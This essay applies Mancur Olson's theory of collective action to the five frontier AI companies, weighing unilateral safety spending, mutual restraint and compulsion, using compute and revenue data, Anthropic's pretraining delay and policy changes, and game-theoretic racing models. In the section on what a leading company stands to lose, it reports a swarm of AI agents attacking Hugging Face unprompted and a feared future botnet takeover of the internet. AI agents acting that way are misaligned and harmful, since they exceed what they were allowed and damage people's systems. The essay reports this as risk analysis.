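# Olson's Theory of Group Size Applied to the Leading AI Companies

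## Olson's theory of group size and the companies it is applied to

The logic of collective action is a theory in economics and political science about when people or organisations with a common interest will act on it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson argued that some small groups tend to act on their common interests but hardly any large groups do. In a large group, each member does better by leaving the work to the others, so the work doesn't get done unless someone forces members to contribute or rewards them separately for doing so. Olson was arguing against a view he found throughout the social sciences, that groups tend to pursue whatever would benefit all their members.

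Frontier companies, which develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability, have a common interest of this sort. If one company's model causes a disaster, the others can expect to lose customers and face harsh new laws along with it. But safety work takes money, researchers and computing time, and a company that slows down for it may fall behind its rivals. Olson's theory generally favours small groups, and there are only about five frontier companies. However, Olson divided small groups into two kinds and was willing to make a prediction for only one.

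### Collective goods and free riding

Olson defined a collective good as one that a group cannot feasibly withhold from any of its members once one of them has it. Exclusion may be physically possible but still infeasible because it costs more than it is worth. For Olson, whether a good is collective also depends on the group. A parade is a collective good to people whose windows overlook the route, but a private good to those who have to buy a seat in the stands. Similarly, a lower risk of an AI disaster benefits every frontier company no matter which one paid for it, while a fix that makes one company's product more reliable may benefit only that company.

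Free riding means enjoying a collective good while leaving others to provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists three conditions that encourage it: each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member probably loses more by contributing than it gains, and one member's decision has little effect on what the others do. A member can then reason that if the others contribute, it will have the good anyway, and if they don't, its own contribution won't be enough, so it should contribute nothing. If everyone reasons like this, nobody produces the good, and if only some do, the group produces it inefficiently.

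With five companies, the condition that each has little effect on the others is doubtful. If a frontier company cancels its safety tests or announces a pause, its rivals are likely to hear about it and respond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about policing. Someone in a country of millions may prefer not to pay for the police, but if there were no police, they may find it worth joining a local patrol, because one more member makes a real difference there.

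A contribution can be a payment, such as the budget of a safety research team, or a restraint. The restraint at issue in AI is pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Racing means developing capabilities at full speed regardless of the state of safety work.

Olson's model of restraint was a market with many sellers. They all want a high price, and they could have one if they all produced less. But a seller that cuts its output alone loses sales and barely moves the price, so each one produces more and the price falls for everybody, even if they all understand what is happening. Olson held that a large group will fail even when its members agree unanimously on what good they want and how to get it, which counts against the hope that shared concern about AI will be enough. His example was taxation. States can draw on patriotism, ideology and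 a common culture, and they provide the law and order on which everyone's income depends, yet he wrote that no major state in modern history had managed to live on voluntary contributions.

### When one member pays alone

For small groups Olson worked out a condition. Call the group's total gain from the good V, the cost of providing it C, and the fraction of the gain that goes to one member F, which is that member's share. The member gains F × V. If it pays the whole cost itself it keeps F × V − C, so it comes out ahead only when

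F > C / V.

A member acts alone only if its share of the group's gain exceeds the cost of the good divided by that gain. If a good costs a tenth of what it is worth to the group, a member will provide it alone only if its share is more than a tenth.

The gain need not be money. Olson said that his argument did not require people to have purely material wants, so a company whose founders care a great deal about avoiding a catastrophe has a larger stake than its financial interest alone.

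Olson separated the question of whether a member will pay for a collective good from how much it will pay. The two differ because the first unit of the good is usually expensive, since it may require setting up an organisation or reaching a minimum scale. After that, a member keeps paying for more until the last unit costs as much as the member itself gains from it. A member that receives 40 percent of the group's benefit stops when another dollar of spending brings the group $2.50, because its own share of that is one dollar. The group as a whole would want spending to continue until another dollar brought in only one dollar. So even a group that voluntarily provides itself with a good will normally provide too little of it, and the member with the largest share will tend to pay more than its proportionate part of the cost.

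The same rule applies to a firm deciding whether to hold back output to keep the price up. The French economist Augustin Cournot had already solved this problem in the nineteenth century. If a 1 percent cut in an industry's output raises the price by 4 percent, only a firm with at least a quarter of the industry's sales has reason to stop expanding. In an industry of a thousand equal firms, a 1 percent cut would have to raise the price by 1,000 percent for any of them to have reason to hold back.

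A made-up case with five companies shows how much depends on the cost of a safety measure. Company 1 has a share of 40 percent, Company 2 has 25, Company 3 has 15, Company 4 has 12 and Company 5 has 8. The measure is worth 100 to the five of them together.

Suppose the measure costs 30. Company 1 gains 40, so it pays for the measure by itself and is 10 better off. None of the other four would do this, since even Company 2 would pay 30 to gain 25. Those four receive 60 between them for nothing. Company 1 might resent that, but it is still better off than it would be without the measure.

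Now suppose the measure costs 60. No company would pay for it alone. Companies 1 and 2 together gain 65, which is 5 more than the cost, so they can both benefit if Company 1 pays between 35 and 40 and Company 2 pays the rest. But Company 2 might notice that Companies 1, 3 and 4 together gain 67. If those three pay, Company 2 gets its 25 free. Company 3 can likewise hope that Companies 1 and 2 will pay. Only Company 1 can't expect the others to pay without it, because the other four together gain exactly 60 and can at best break even.

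All five companies could instead split the cost in proportion to their shares, paying 24, 15, 9, 7.20 and 4.80. Each would then keep two-fifths of its gain, from 16 for Company 1 to 3.20 for Company 5. Every company prefers this to having no measure, but would rather pay nothing while the others went ahead.

Unequal shares help in the cheaper case, where the cost is 30. If each of the five had a 20 percent share, none would pay that cost alone. For this reason, Olson expected groups with unequal members to do better than groups of the same size with equal members.

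### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson distinguishes three types of group. In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough from the good to pay its whole cost alone. The five companies are a privileged group when the measure costs 30. In an intermediate group, no member would pay the whole cost alone, but members notice whether others contribute. The five companies are an intermediate group when the measure costs 60. A latent group is so large that no one notices whether any single member contributes.

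The same companies can form different types of group depending on which good they are trying to provide. One company might be able to afford to develop a common set of safety tests and give them away, but it almost certainly could not afford to go a year without training larger models. An argument about the group that the frontier companies form can easily go wrong if it switches between these two goods.

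A privileged group does not always get its good, since Olson claimed only a presumption that it would. Suppose the measure in the example costs 20. Companies 1 and 2 would now each pay for it alone if necessary, but each would much rather the other did, so both may wait. Olson thought the members of such a group were unlikely to make this mistake permanently. That is more reassuring for a tariff than for AI, where a delay of a year or two could do most of the damage.

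Olson called the intermediate case indeterminate. He considered a group of this size that already has its collective good, in which one member stops paying. The others notice because their own bills go up. They may stop paying too, and then the good disappears. The first member can foresee this and may keep paying to prevent it, or it may bet that the others will keep paying without it. "He might; or he might not," Olson wrote. Whether the bet succeeds depends on what the others do, which depends on what they expect of the first member. He compared the situation to oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers, and saw no way to get a general solution from the game theory of his day. He did conclude that an intermediate group never gets its good without some coordination, if only a tacit understanding.

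Olson was more hopeful in his dictionary entry *collective action* (2008). He wrote that two large firms with an equal interest in some benefit for their industry have an incentive to keep bargaining until they reach the best outcome for both, and that sufficiently small groups will normally obtain their collective goods through voluntary cooperation. He added that they must have time to bargain, which frontier companies that release new models every few months may not have.

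Whether a group is intermediate or latent depends on what its members can see as well as on how many there are. Olson allowed that a group could make its members' behaviour easier to notice by publicising who had contributed and who had not, but he doubited that groups could do much beyond improving information in this way. Better information may still matter a good deal in AI, because rivals can read a published safety report but can't easily see how much computing power a company gives to safety research, or what it does with models it has not released. On those matters, five companies could behave more like a latent group than their number would suggest.

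A latent group needs what Olson called selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether the individual member contributes. The collective good cannot serve as one because members receive it whether or not they contribute. A selective incentive works only if it is worth more to the member than the member's share of the cost. Labour unions use the closed shop, which makes membership a condition of employment. Olson described how many farm organisations deduct their dues from the rebates that farmers get from associated cooperatives. Professional associations of doctors and lawyers offer members insurance, referrals and certification. A tax is a selective incentive too, since the state punishes those who do not pay. For frontier companies, a fine for skipping safety tests would qualify, as would a government contract open only to companies that run them.

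### Why larger groups do worse

Olson gave three cumulative reasons why larger groups do worse. One is that each member gets a smaller share of the benefit it produces for the group. In a group of ten identical members, that share is a tenth, compared with a millionth in a group of a million. Members therefore have less reason to act, and the group falls further short of the amount of the collective good it would want.

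Another reason is that in a larger group, a small subset of members is less likely to gain by acting together. If a measure is again worth 100 in total and costs 30, any two of five equal companies gain 40 together and can cover the cost. With ten equal companies, it takes four to come out ahead, and with a hundred it takes thirty-one.

The remaining reason is the cost of organising, which covers finding the members, talking to them, bargaining over who pays, and staffing whatever body they set up. A group has to meet a minimum cost before it gets any of the good, and that minimum rises with the number of members, even if the cost per member falls.

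The arithmetic above assumes a fixed gain of 100, split among more companies as the group grows. The arithmetic is different for what Olson called inclusive goods, whose benefit grows as members join. Economists have since disputed how much group size matters for these goods.

Olson's evidence that small numbers help came partly from committees. He cited the researcher John James, who found that in one large bank, subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members, while those that did not averaged 14. Subcommittees of the US Senate averaged 5.4. Five frontier companies would be a group of similar size. But the members of a bank committee work for the same employer and do not give up market share to one another when they agree, so this is weak evidence about competing firms.

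### The frontier companies in late 2026

Applying Olson's theory to AI requires a list of the group's members and some idea of their size. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates how much computing power ("compute") the leading developers use to do research and to train and run models. It expresses the total as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five frontier companies for December 2025. The last column below shows each company's share of their combined total.

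| Company | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Part of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX acquired. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because outsiders have to guess how much of the parent company's computing power goes to its frontier AI division. Google DeepMind may well have been the largest of the five.

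If the gains from safety were proportional to compute, OpenAI would pay alone for any measure that cost less than about 28 percent of its total value to the five companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind together could cover one that cost up to 54 percent. The real companies are closer in size than those in the hypothetical case, so a single company would pay for fewer measures. However, compute only roughly approximates a share in Olson's sense, because a company's stake in safety depends on what it has to lose. Google and Meta have large businesses outside frontier AI that a disaster, or the laws that followed one, could also hurt.

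The companies rank differently by revenue. In *An update on AI's most important number*, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) reported that Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July 2026, compared with more than $40 billion for OpenAI in August. When customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue while OpenAI counts only its share, which makes Anthropic look larger by comparison. Anthropic's rate had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes in *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

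Compute spending is shifting as well. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that OpenAI's spending was growing more slowly, about tripling each year. Which company is largest therefore depends on the measure and can change within months. This complicates Olson's condition, which identifies the member with the largest stake as the most likely to pay, because a company that expects a rival to overtake it soon might reasonably wait rather than pay.

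Observers also disagree about which companies belong in the group. The commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, called the frontier "a two-horse race" between Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) uses "frontier" more broadly, in principle including developers with fewer resources whose models are globally competitive, such as the leading Chinese ones. Epoch AI started with American companies largely because it knew them better.

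The Chinese companies hardly count when measured by resources, but they are much closer to the leaders in capability. Together they owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The six leading ones earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The same page shows that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index of cyber capabilities. The leading open-weight model on that index is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

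Resources are the better test of which companies might pay for safety, and capability is the better test of which could undermine it, since a company with modest revenue and a model half a year behind the best can still cause an accident that hurts everyone. The choice of test does not affect whether any company pays alone. Counting the Chinese companies, or even the whole public, as members raises the group's gain V and lowers each company's share F in proportion, so the amount a given company gains, F × V, stays the same. A larger group does change how many parties a bargain has to include and how far a single company's spending falls short of the group's interest. Entry, the arrival of a new company able to build models at or near the frontier, can change the list at any time.

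The companies are also less separate than the members in Olson's model. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic rents computing power from Google, and that both rent some from SpaceX. A company that supplies its rivals could withhold computing power from them, which might serve as a selective incentive from inside the group, but it also earns income from their growth.

### Three answers

There are three answers to whether these companies can provide safety without compulsion. One is that a single company will pay for it alone, because it has enough at stake to justify the whole cost. This answer treats the frontier companies as what Olson called a privileged group, and it is most plausible for measures that cost little relative to the harm they prevent.

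Another answer is that the companies will restrain one another. It treats them as an intermediate group and depends on each being able to see what the others are doing and respond in time. Olson's theory allows this outcome but does not predict it.

The last answer is that the companies need outside compulsion, most likely from governments, in the form of selective incentives that they cannot or will not create for themselves. Someone can hold this view even if they think the five companies are an intermediate group rather than a latent one. An intermediate group might or might not provide the good, and they need only think that this uncertainty is too great a risk when the good is protection from a catastrophe.

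## The view that one company will pay for safety by itself

The most hopeful way to apply Olson's theory is to treat the frontier companies as a privileged group, in which one member will pay for safety whatever the others do. The companies then don't need to trust, watch or punish one another. Anthropic is the obvious candidate because its leaders have long argued that a single company can make the whole industry safer, and in 2026 it accepted several delays that they describe as voluntary.

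### What a leading company stands to lose

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. The damage was minimal. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

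A company whose models did something like that could lose much of its value through lawsuits, departing customers and harsh new laws. Anthropic has a lot of value to lose, having entered the stock market on November 19, 2026, after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster would cost a company $400 billion. A research programme that lowers the chance of the disaster by a tenth of a percentage point is then worth $400 million to the company, which should be willing to pay up to that amount even if its rivals contribute nothing and enjoy the same protection. The company also has a reason to publish what it learns, since a disaster at a rival could expose it to the same backlash.

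Safety work can also bring a company benefits that its rivals don't share, such as customers who want a reliable product, researchers who want to work somewhere responsible, and fewer incidents of its own. These private returns make Olson's condition easier to meet. If they are worth B, the company comes out ahead when

F × V + B > C.

In the earlier example with five companies, no company would pay alone for a measure that cost 60, because even Company 1 gained only 40 from it. If the measure also brought Company 1 extra business worth 25, its total gain would be 65, so it would pay for the measure alone.

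The financial part of this argument is limited because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a disaster did $5 trillion of damage, a company worth $500 billion would have a financial reason to worry about only the first tenth of it. For the worst risks, the argument has to depend on what the people in charge care about besides money.

### The race to the top

Amodei calls his version of the argument a "race to the top". He set it out most fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on November 30, 2026. He argues that a company that builds AI carefully can lower the risk from everyone's models, because other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes. Its good practices also attract talented people, which pushes rivals to match those practices, and its published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. He says the aim is to show that responsible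 practices are possible and then use "market-like forces" to spread them, not to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it happens without central direction. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, but considers the race to the top a powerful way to counteract it.

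There is some evidence for this beyond the anecdote. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies have since introduced filters like its own against bioweapons questions. The company is judging its own influence here, and its rivals may have had other reasons. Still, one would expect this if the argument were right. As for customers, Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts after the company refused demands from the Pentagon, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which cites Axios. But that refusal made headlines, and customers may never hear about a careful security programme.

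In the simplest kind of privileged group, a member pays because its share of the common benefit is so large. In the race to the top, much of the motive is the private return, and safety for everyone is partly a by-product. Olson similarly explained large lobbying organisations as by-products of the other things those organisations do for their members. By-products can be substantial, but which ones a company produces depends on the private return. Recruits and customers can reward only what they can see. They also reward a company for being different from its rivals, so the leader's advantage shrinks as rivals catch up, and it needs a new practice to stand out.

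The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that the recruitment signal could be misleading. Candidates who want to seem a good cultural fit at Anthropic may tell the companies they turn down about a practice they don't care much about. His larger objection is that Anthropic is racing on both safety and capability. Its effort to build the most capable AI pushes others to do the same, and he considers the safety standard at the "top" woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company but that being ahead also accelerates the field. A company in that position adds to the danger while paying to reduce it, and one can't tell from its safety spending alone which effect is larger.

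### What Anthropic has done alone

The November essay also lists steps that Anthropic has taken without waiting for its rivals. The largest is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to align the model better and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft. No incident prompted the delay, and he said the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay let Anthropic move staff into security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

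Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as an experiment. The delay is a small step against recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

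Other steps concern models that already exist. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, and it has given outside evaluators much the same access as its employees.

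Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The revenue figures from You and Bye and from EconoTimes allow a very rough estimate of the cost. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by about $16 billion in the three months to the end of October. If a late model delayed similar growth by six weeks, annualized revenue would be about $7 billion lower than otherwise until the company caught up. The true cost is probably smaller, because Anthropic can keep selling and improving its existing models.

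Some readers doubted that Anthropic gave anything up by pausing. Under a post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would now use its computing power for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, somebody inside the company would expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing the original schedule. Investors did not seem alarmed. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. But the shares had fallen below their offering price the week before, and one morning's movement is weak evidence.

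The waiting period is more revealing, because Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days but Anthropic adopted 14. He said that Anthropic may lengthen the period and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately working on its successor. Still, the gap fits Olson's prediction that a member acting alone will provide less of a good than the group would want.

### Where unilateral action stops

Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made conditional promises. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards ready. If it could not do so in time, it would pause development and deployment, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic was promising to bear a potentially enormous cost alone, which is the closest the record comes to the strong version of the privileged-group view.

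Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. The company dropped that promise in the version that took effect on February 24, 2026. In the introduction to the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it attributed the change to "a collective action problem". The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

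In a post published the same day, Anthropic gave more detailed reasons, including cost. It had been able to introduce its third level of safeguards, which mainly protect against chemical and biological weapons, by itself and "at reasonable costs". It doubted it could do the same for higher levels, some of which might be impossible to reach without collective action. For example, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, has defined a security standard meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers. RAND thinks this standard is currently impossible to meet and that companies would probably need help from the national security community.

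Anthropic's other reasons were that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Longer studies were so slow that more powerful models had appeared before the results came in. This uncertainty matters for the privileged-group view because a company that doesn't know how large the danger is can hardly tell whether a safety measure is worth its cost.

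In the policy, Anthropic also wrote that if one developer paused while others pressed ahead without strong protections, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to a newsletter cited in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), Anthropic said more bluntly that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

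If this is right, a company that stops training alone may pay an enormous cost and get very little safety in return, or even end up less safe than before. The lack of safety is a more basic problem than the cost, because Olson's condition assumes that a member that pays the cost gets the good. Even a founder who cared only about preventing a catastrophe would then have no reason to stop alone.

However, any company can use this argument, and it recommends what would also be most profitable. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated it with numbers: if you think things have about an 80 percent chance of going well when your company moves fast, but only 60 percent when a rival does, you would expect stopping alone to make things worse. But if every frontier company believes that it is the most careful one, none of them will stop, and at least four of the five will be wrong. In *Who Should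 Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is similarly uneasy about leaving the decision to Amodei, because Anthropic was winning the commercial race when it called for everyone to slow down.

The February policy still promises to delay development in some cases, depending on what competitors do. Suppose Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If instead all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, still includes an appendix on competitors.

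The promise about a lead makes sense in Olson's terms, because a company that is far ahead can slow down without losing its place. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. That suggests the capability part of the condition may be close to being met. But the promise may rarely apply, because if American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, Anthropic will struggle to find clear evidence that no rival is about to catch up.

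Amodei has also made a larger promise, that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it came to believe that nobody could build it safely. Otherwise, he calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because the benefits are great. He does not explain how his promise fits with the policy's warning about stopping alone.

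Judging by what Anthropic has done, the group looks privileged for published research, safety tests, misuse filters and delays of a few weeks, but not for a stop of a year or more. A delay of several months would use up a typical lead, and so far no company has shown that it would accept one alone.

### When several companies could each pay

Olson noted in a footnote that even a privileged group may go without a good if several members could each pay for it but all wait for someone else to do so. Game theory can show how likely this is.

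In the earlier example, a measure costs 20, and Company 1 gains 40 from it while Company 2 gains 25. Each company decides whether to pay the whole cost or wait, without knowing what the other will do. If both pay, they duplicate the work. In each cell below, Company 1's net gain comes first.

| | Company 2 pays | Company 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 pays** | 20, 5 | 20, 25 |
| **Company 1 waits** | 40, 5 | 0, 0 |

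If Company 1 expects Company 2 to pay, it should wait and collect 40. If it expects Company 2 to wait, it should pay and keep 20. Company 2 faces the same choice with smaller payoffs. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, or equilibria, in which one company pays and the other waits. Each company prefers the one in which the other pays. Game theorists call this a game of chicken.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each company pays with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between paying and waiting. Company 1 gets 20 if it pays. If it waits, it gets 40 times the probability that Company 2 pays, so it is indifferent when that probability is one half. Company 2 gets 5 if it pays. If it waits, it gets 25 times the probability that Company 1 pays, so it is indifferent when that probability is one fifth. The chance that both wait is therefore 4/5 × 1/2, or 40 percent,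 and in that case neither buys the measure, although either would have bought it alone.

Company 1 has more at stake but pays less often. Company 2 barely profits from paying, so even a small chance that Company 1 will pay is enough to make Company 2 willing to wait. On average, each company ends up with exactly what it would get by always paying, 20 for Company 1 and 5 for Company 2, so neither benefits from the presence of another company that could afford the measure.

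If G₁ and G₂ are the two companies' own gains, the chance that nobody pays is

(C / G₁) × (C / G₂).

Halving the cost cuts the chance of failure to a quarter, from 10 percent at a cost of 10 to 2.5 percent at a cost of 5. Waiting is therefore a minor problem for the cheapest measures. The problem grows with the number of companies. If two companies each gain 20 from a measure that costs 10, the chance that both wait is 25 percent. With five such companies, the chance that all of them wait is about 42 percent, because each has more rivals to rely on.

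Real companies don't decide at random, and they can watch one another and change their minds, so there is good reason to think, as Olson did, that they would not wait forever. But being able to pay later makes waiting less risky, which can prolong the delay. Who pays will probably depend on what the companies expect of one another. If one company convinces its rivals that it won't pay, they must either pay or go without. Anthropic would have trouble convincing its rivals that it won't pay for research or safety tests, because it has spent years telling everyone that it will do such work anyway.

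## The view that the companies can hold one another to restraint

A company that won't be the only one to stop training may still stop if its rivals do. This is the hope for what Olson called an intermediate group. No company then has to carry the burden for everyone, but each has to expect its rivals to slow down too, and has to find out soon enough if they don't. Olson left the outcome open, and later researchers have tried to work out what decides it.

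### What makes cooperation likelier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the problem as a game between two companies. A company cooperates if it keeps its investment in safety at an acceptable level, and defects if it lets it fall below that level to move faster. Companies that cooperate in this sense can still compete over everything else.

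Suppose a company gets a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates while its rival defects, c if it defects while its rival cooperates, and d if both defect. If it thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Cooperation therefore becomes more likely when the company trusts its rival more (higher p), values mutual care more (higher a), loses less by being careful alone (higher b), gains less by cheating a careful rival (lower c), or would be hurt more by mutual carelessness (lower d).

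These conditions interact, as in a made-up case where a is 10, b is 2, c is 8 and d is 4. Cooperating leaves the company 2 better off than defecting if its rival cooperates, and 2 worse off if its rival defects, so it should cooperate whenever it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same. If the prospect of lawsuits cut the reward for cheating from 8 to 6, any chance above one in three would be enough. But if the reward were 12, the company would do better to cheat even if it were certain that its rival would cooperate.

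Askell and colleagues considered a single round of this game too pessimistic, because real companies deal with each other repeatedly. A company that cheats can expect retaliation later, which makes cheating less attractive. However, they noted that very rapid progress in AI would make the game more like a single round. They also expected cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are close together, since a little cheating can then change who is ahead. Both points suggest that cooperation would be difficult for today's frontier companies, which are rarely more than a few months apart and are progressing faster.

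Companies in other industries have tried to regulate themselves. American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care, and nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Askell and colleagues reported that observers generally consider the nuclear programme more successful, perhaps because it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor it and impose real sanctions. Its success is therefore weak support for the hope that the AI companies can manage without a regulator.

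### Two firms that choose their speed

A game with two options leaves out how fast each company moves and how far ahead it is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, modeled both and asked when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

In the model, two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so it never falls. The frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a constant speed g between zero and one, and neither firm can speed it up.

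There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a risk of disaster at every moment. This risk, which economists call a hazard, stays the same or increases as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever was ahead. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up.

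Before any disaster, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development itself costs nothing, and both firms discount future profits at rate r.

In this model, a racing firm goes at full speed in every situation. A pacing firm's speed depends on where it and its rival are. If it is behind, it goes at full speed until it catches up. If it is ahead, it may continue to some distance above the threshold, but then it stops until its rival or safety catches up. When two pacing firms are level, they go at full speed below the threshold and at speed g once they reach it. If they are a little above it, they pause. If they are far above it, they race, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety.

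### When both firms do better by pacing

Fudenberg and Koh looked for equilibria, pairs of strategies from which neither firm gains by departing. Take two firms that are level and exactly at the threshold. If both pace forever, each firm is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β))

times its current profit. If both race forever, each is worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + h),

where h is what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the real, rising one. Pacing is therefore better for both firms when

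h > (1 − g)(α − β).

The left side is the danger of racing, and the right side is the extra profit growth that both firms get by racing rather than pacing. If the danger is smaller than the extra growth, each firm does better by racing no matter what its rival does, and pacing cannot last.

Whether racing can last depends on a higher cutoff. Suppose one firm is slightly ahead and its rival will race no matter what. If the leader slows to speed g, it keeps the frontier at the threshold until the rival catches up. During that time, the leader avoids the hazard but gives up (1 − g)α in growth from its own capability, while its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. The leader therefore keeps racing as long as h is no more than (1 − g)α.

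One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples sets α to 2, β to 1, r to 3 and g to one half. The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is ten years, racing adds 20 percentage points a year to the growth of a firm's own profit and subtracts 10 from its rival's, and the firms discount the future at 30 percent a year. The two cutoffs are then 5 and 10 percent a year. The table shows what a firm is worth, in years of current profit, at different levels of danger.

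| Effective hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.35 | 4.00 | Racing only |
| 7% | 3.70 | 4.00 | Racing or pacing |
| 9% | 3.45 | 4.00 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% | 3.13 | 4.00 | Pacing only |

In the example, the hazard is 9 percent and each firm is worth 16 percent more if both slow down. Yet both may keep racing, because neither can get the better outcome by slowing down on its own. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm at the threshold with a small lead. The firm is worth 3.45 years of profit if it races at once, and 3.40 if it slows down, lets its rival catch up and then finds that the rival keeps racing.

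By their formulas, slowing down is worth 3.70 years if the rival does pace once it has caught up. The leader risks losing 0.05 years for a chance to gain 0.25 years. By the reasoning of Askell and colleagues, it should slow down if it thinks the chance that its rival will respond in kind is more than about one in six. In this example, at least, a company doesn't need to trust its rivals much for restraint to be worth trying.

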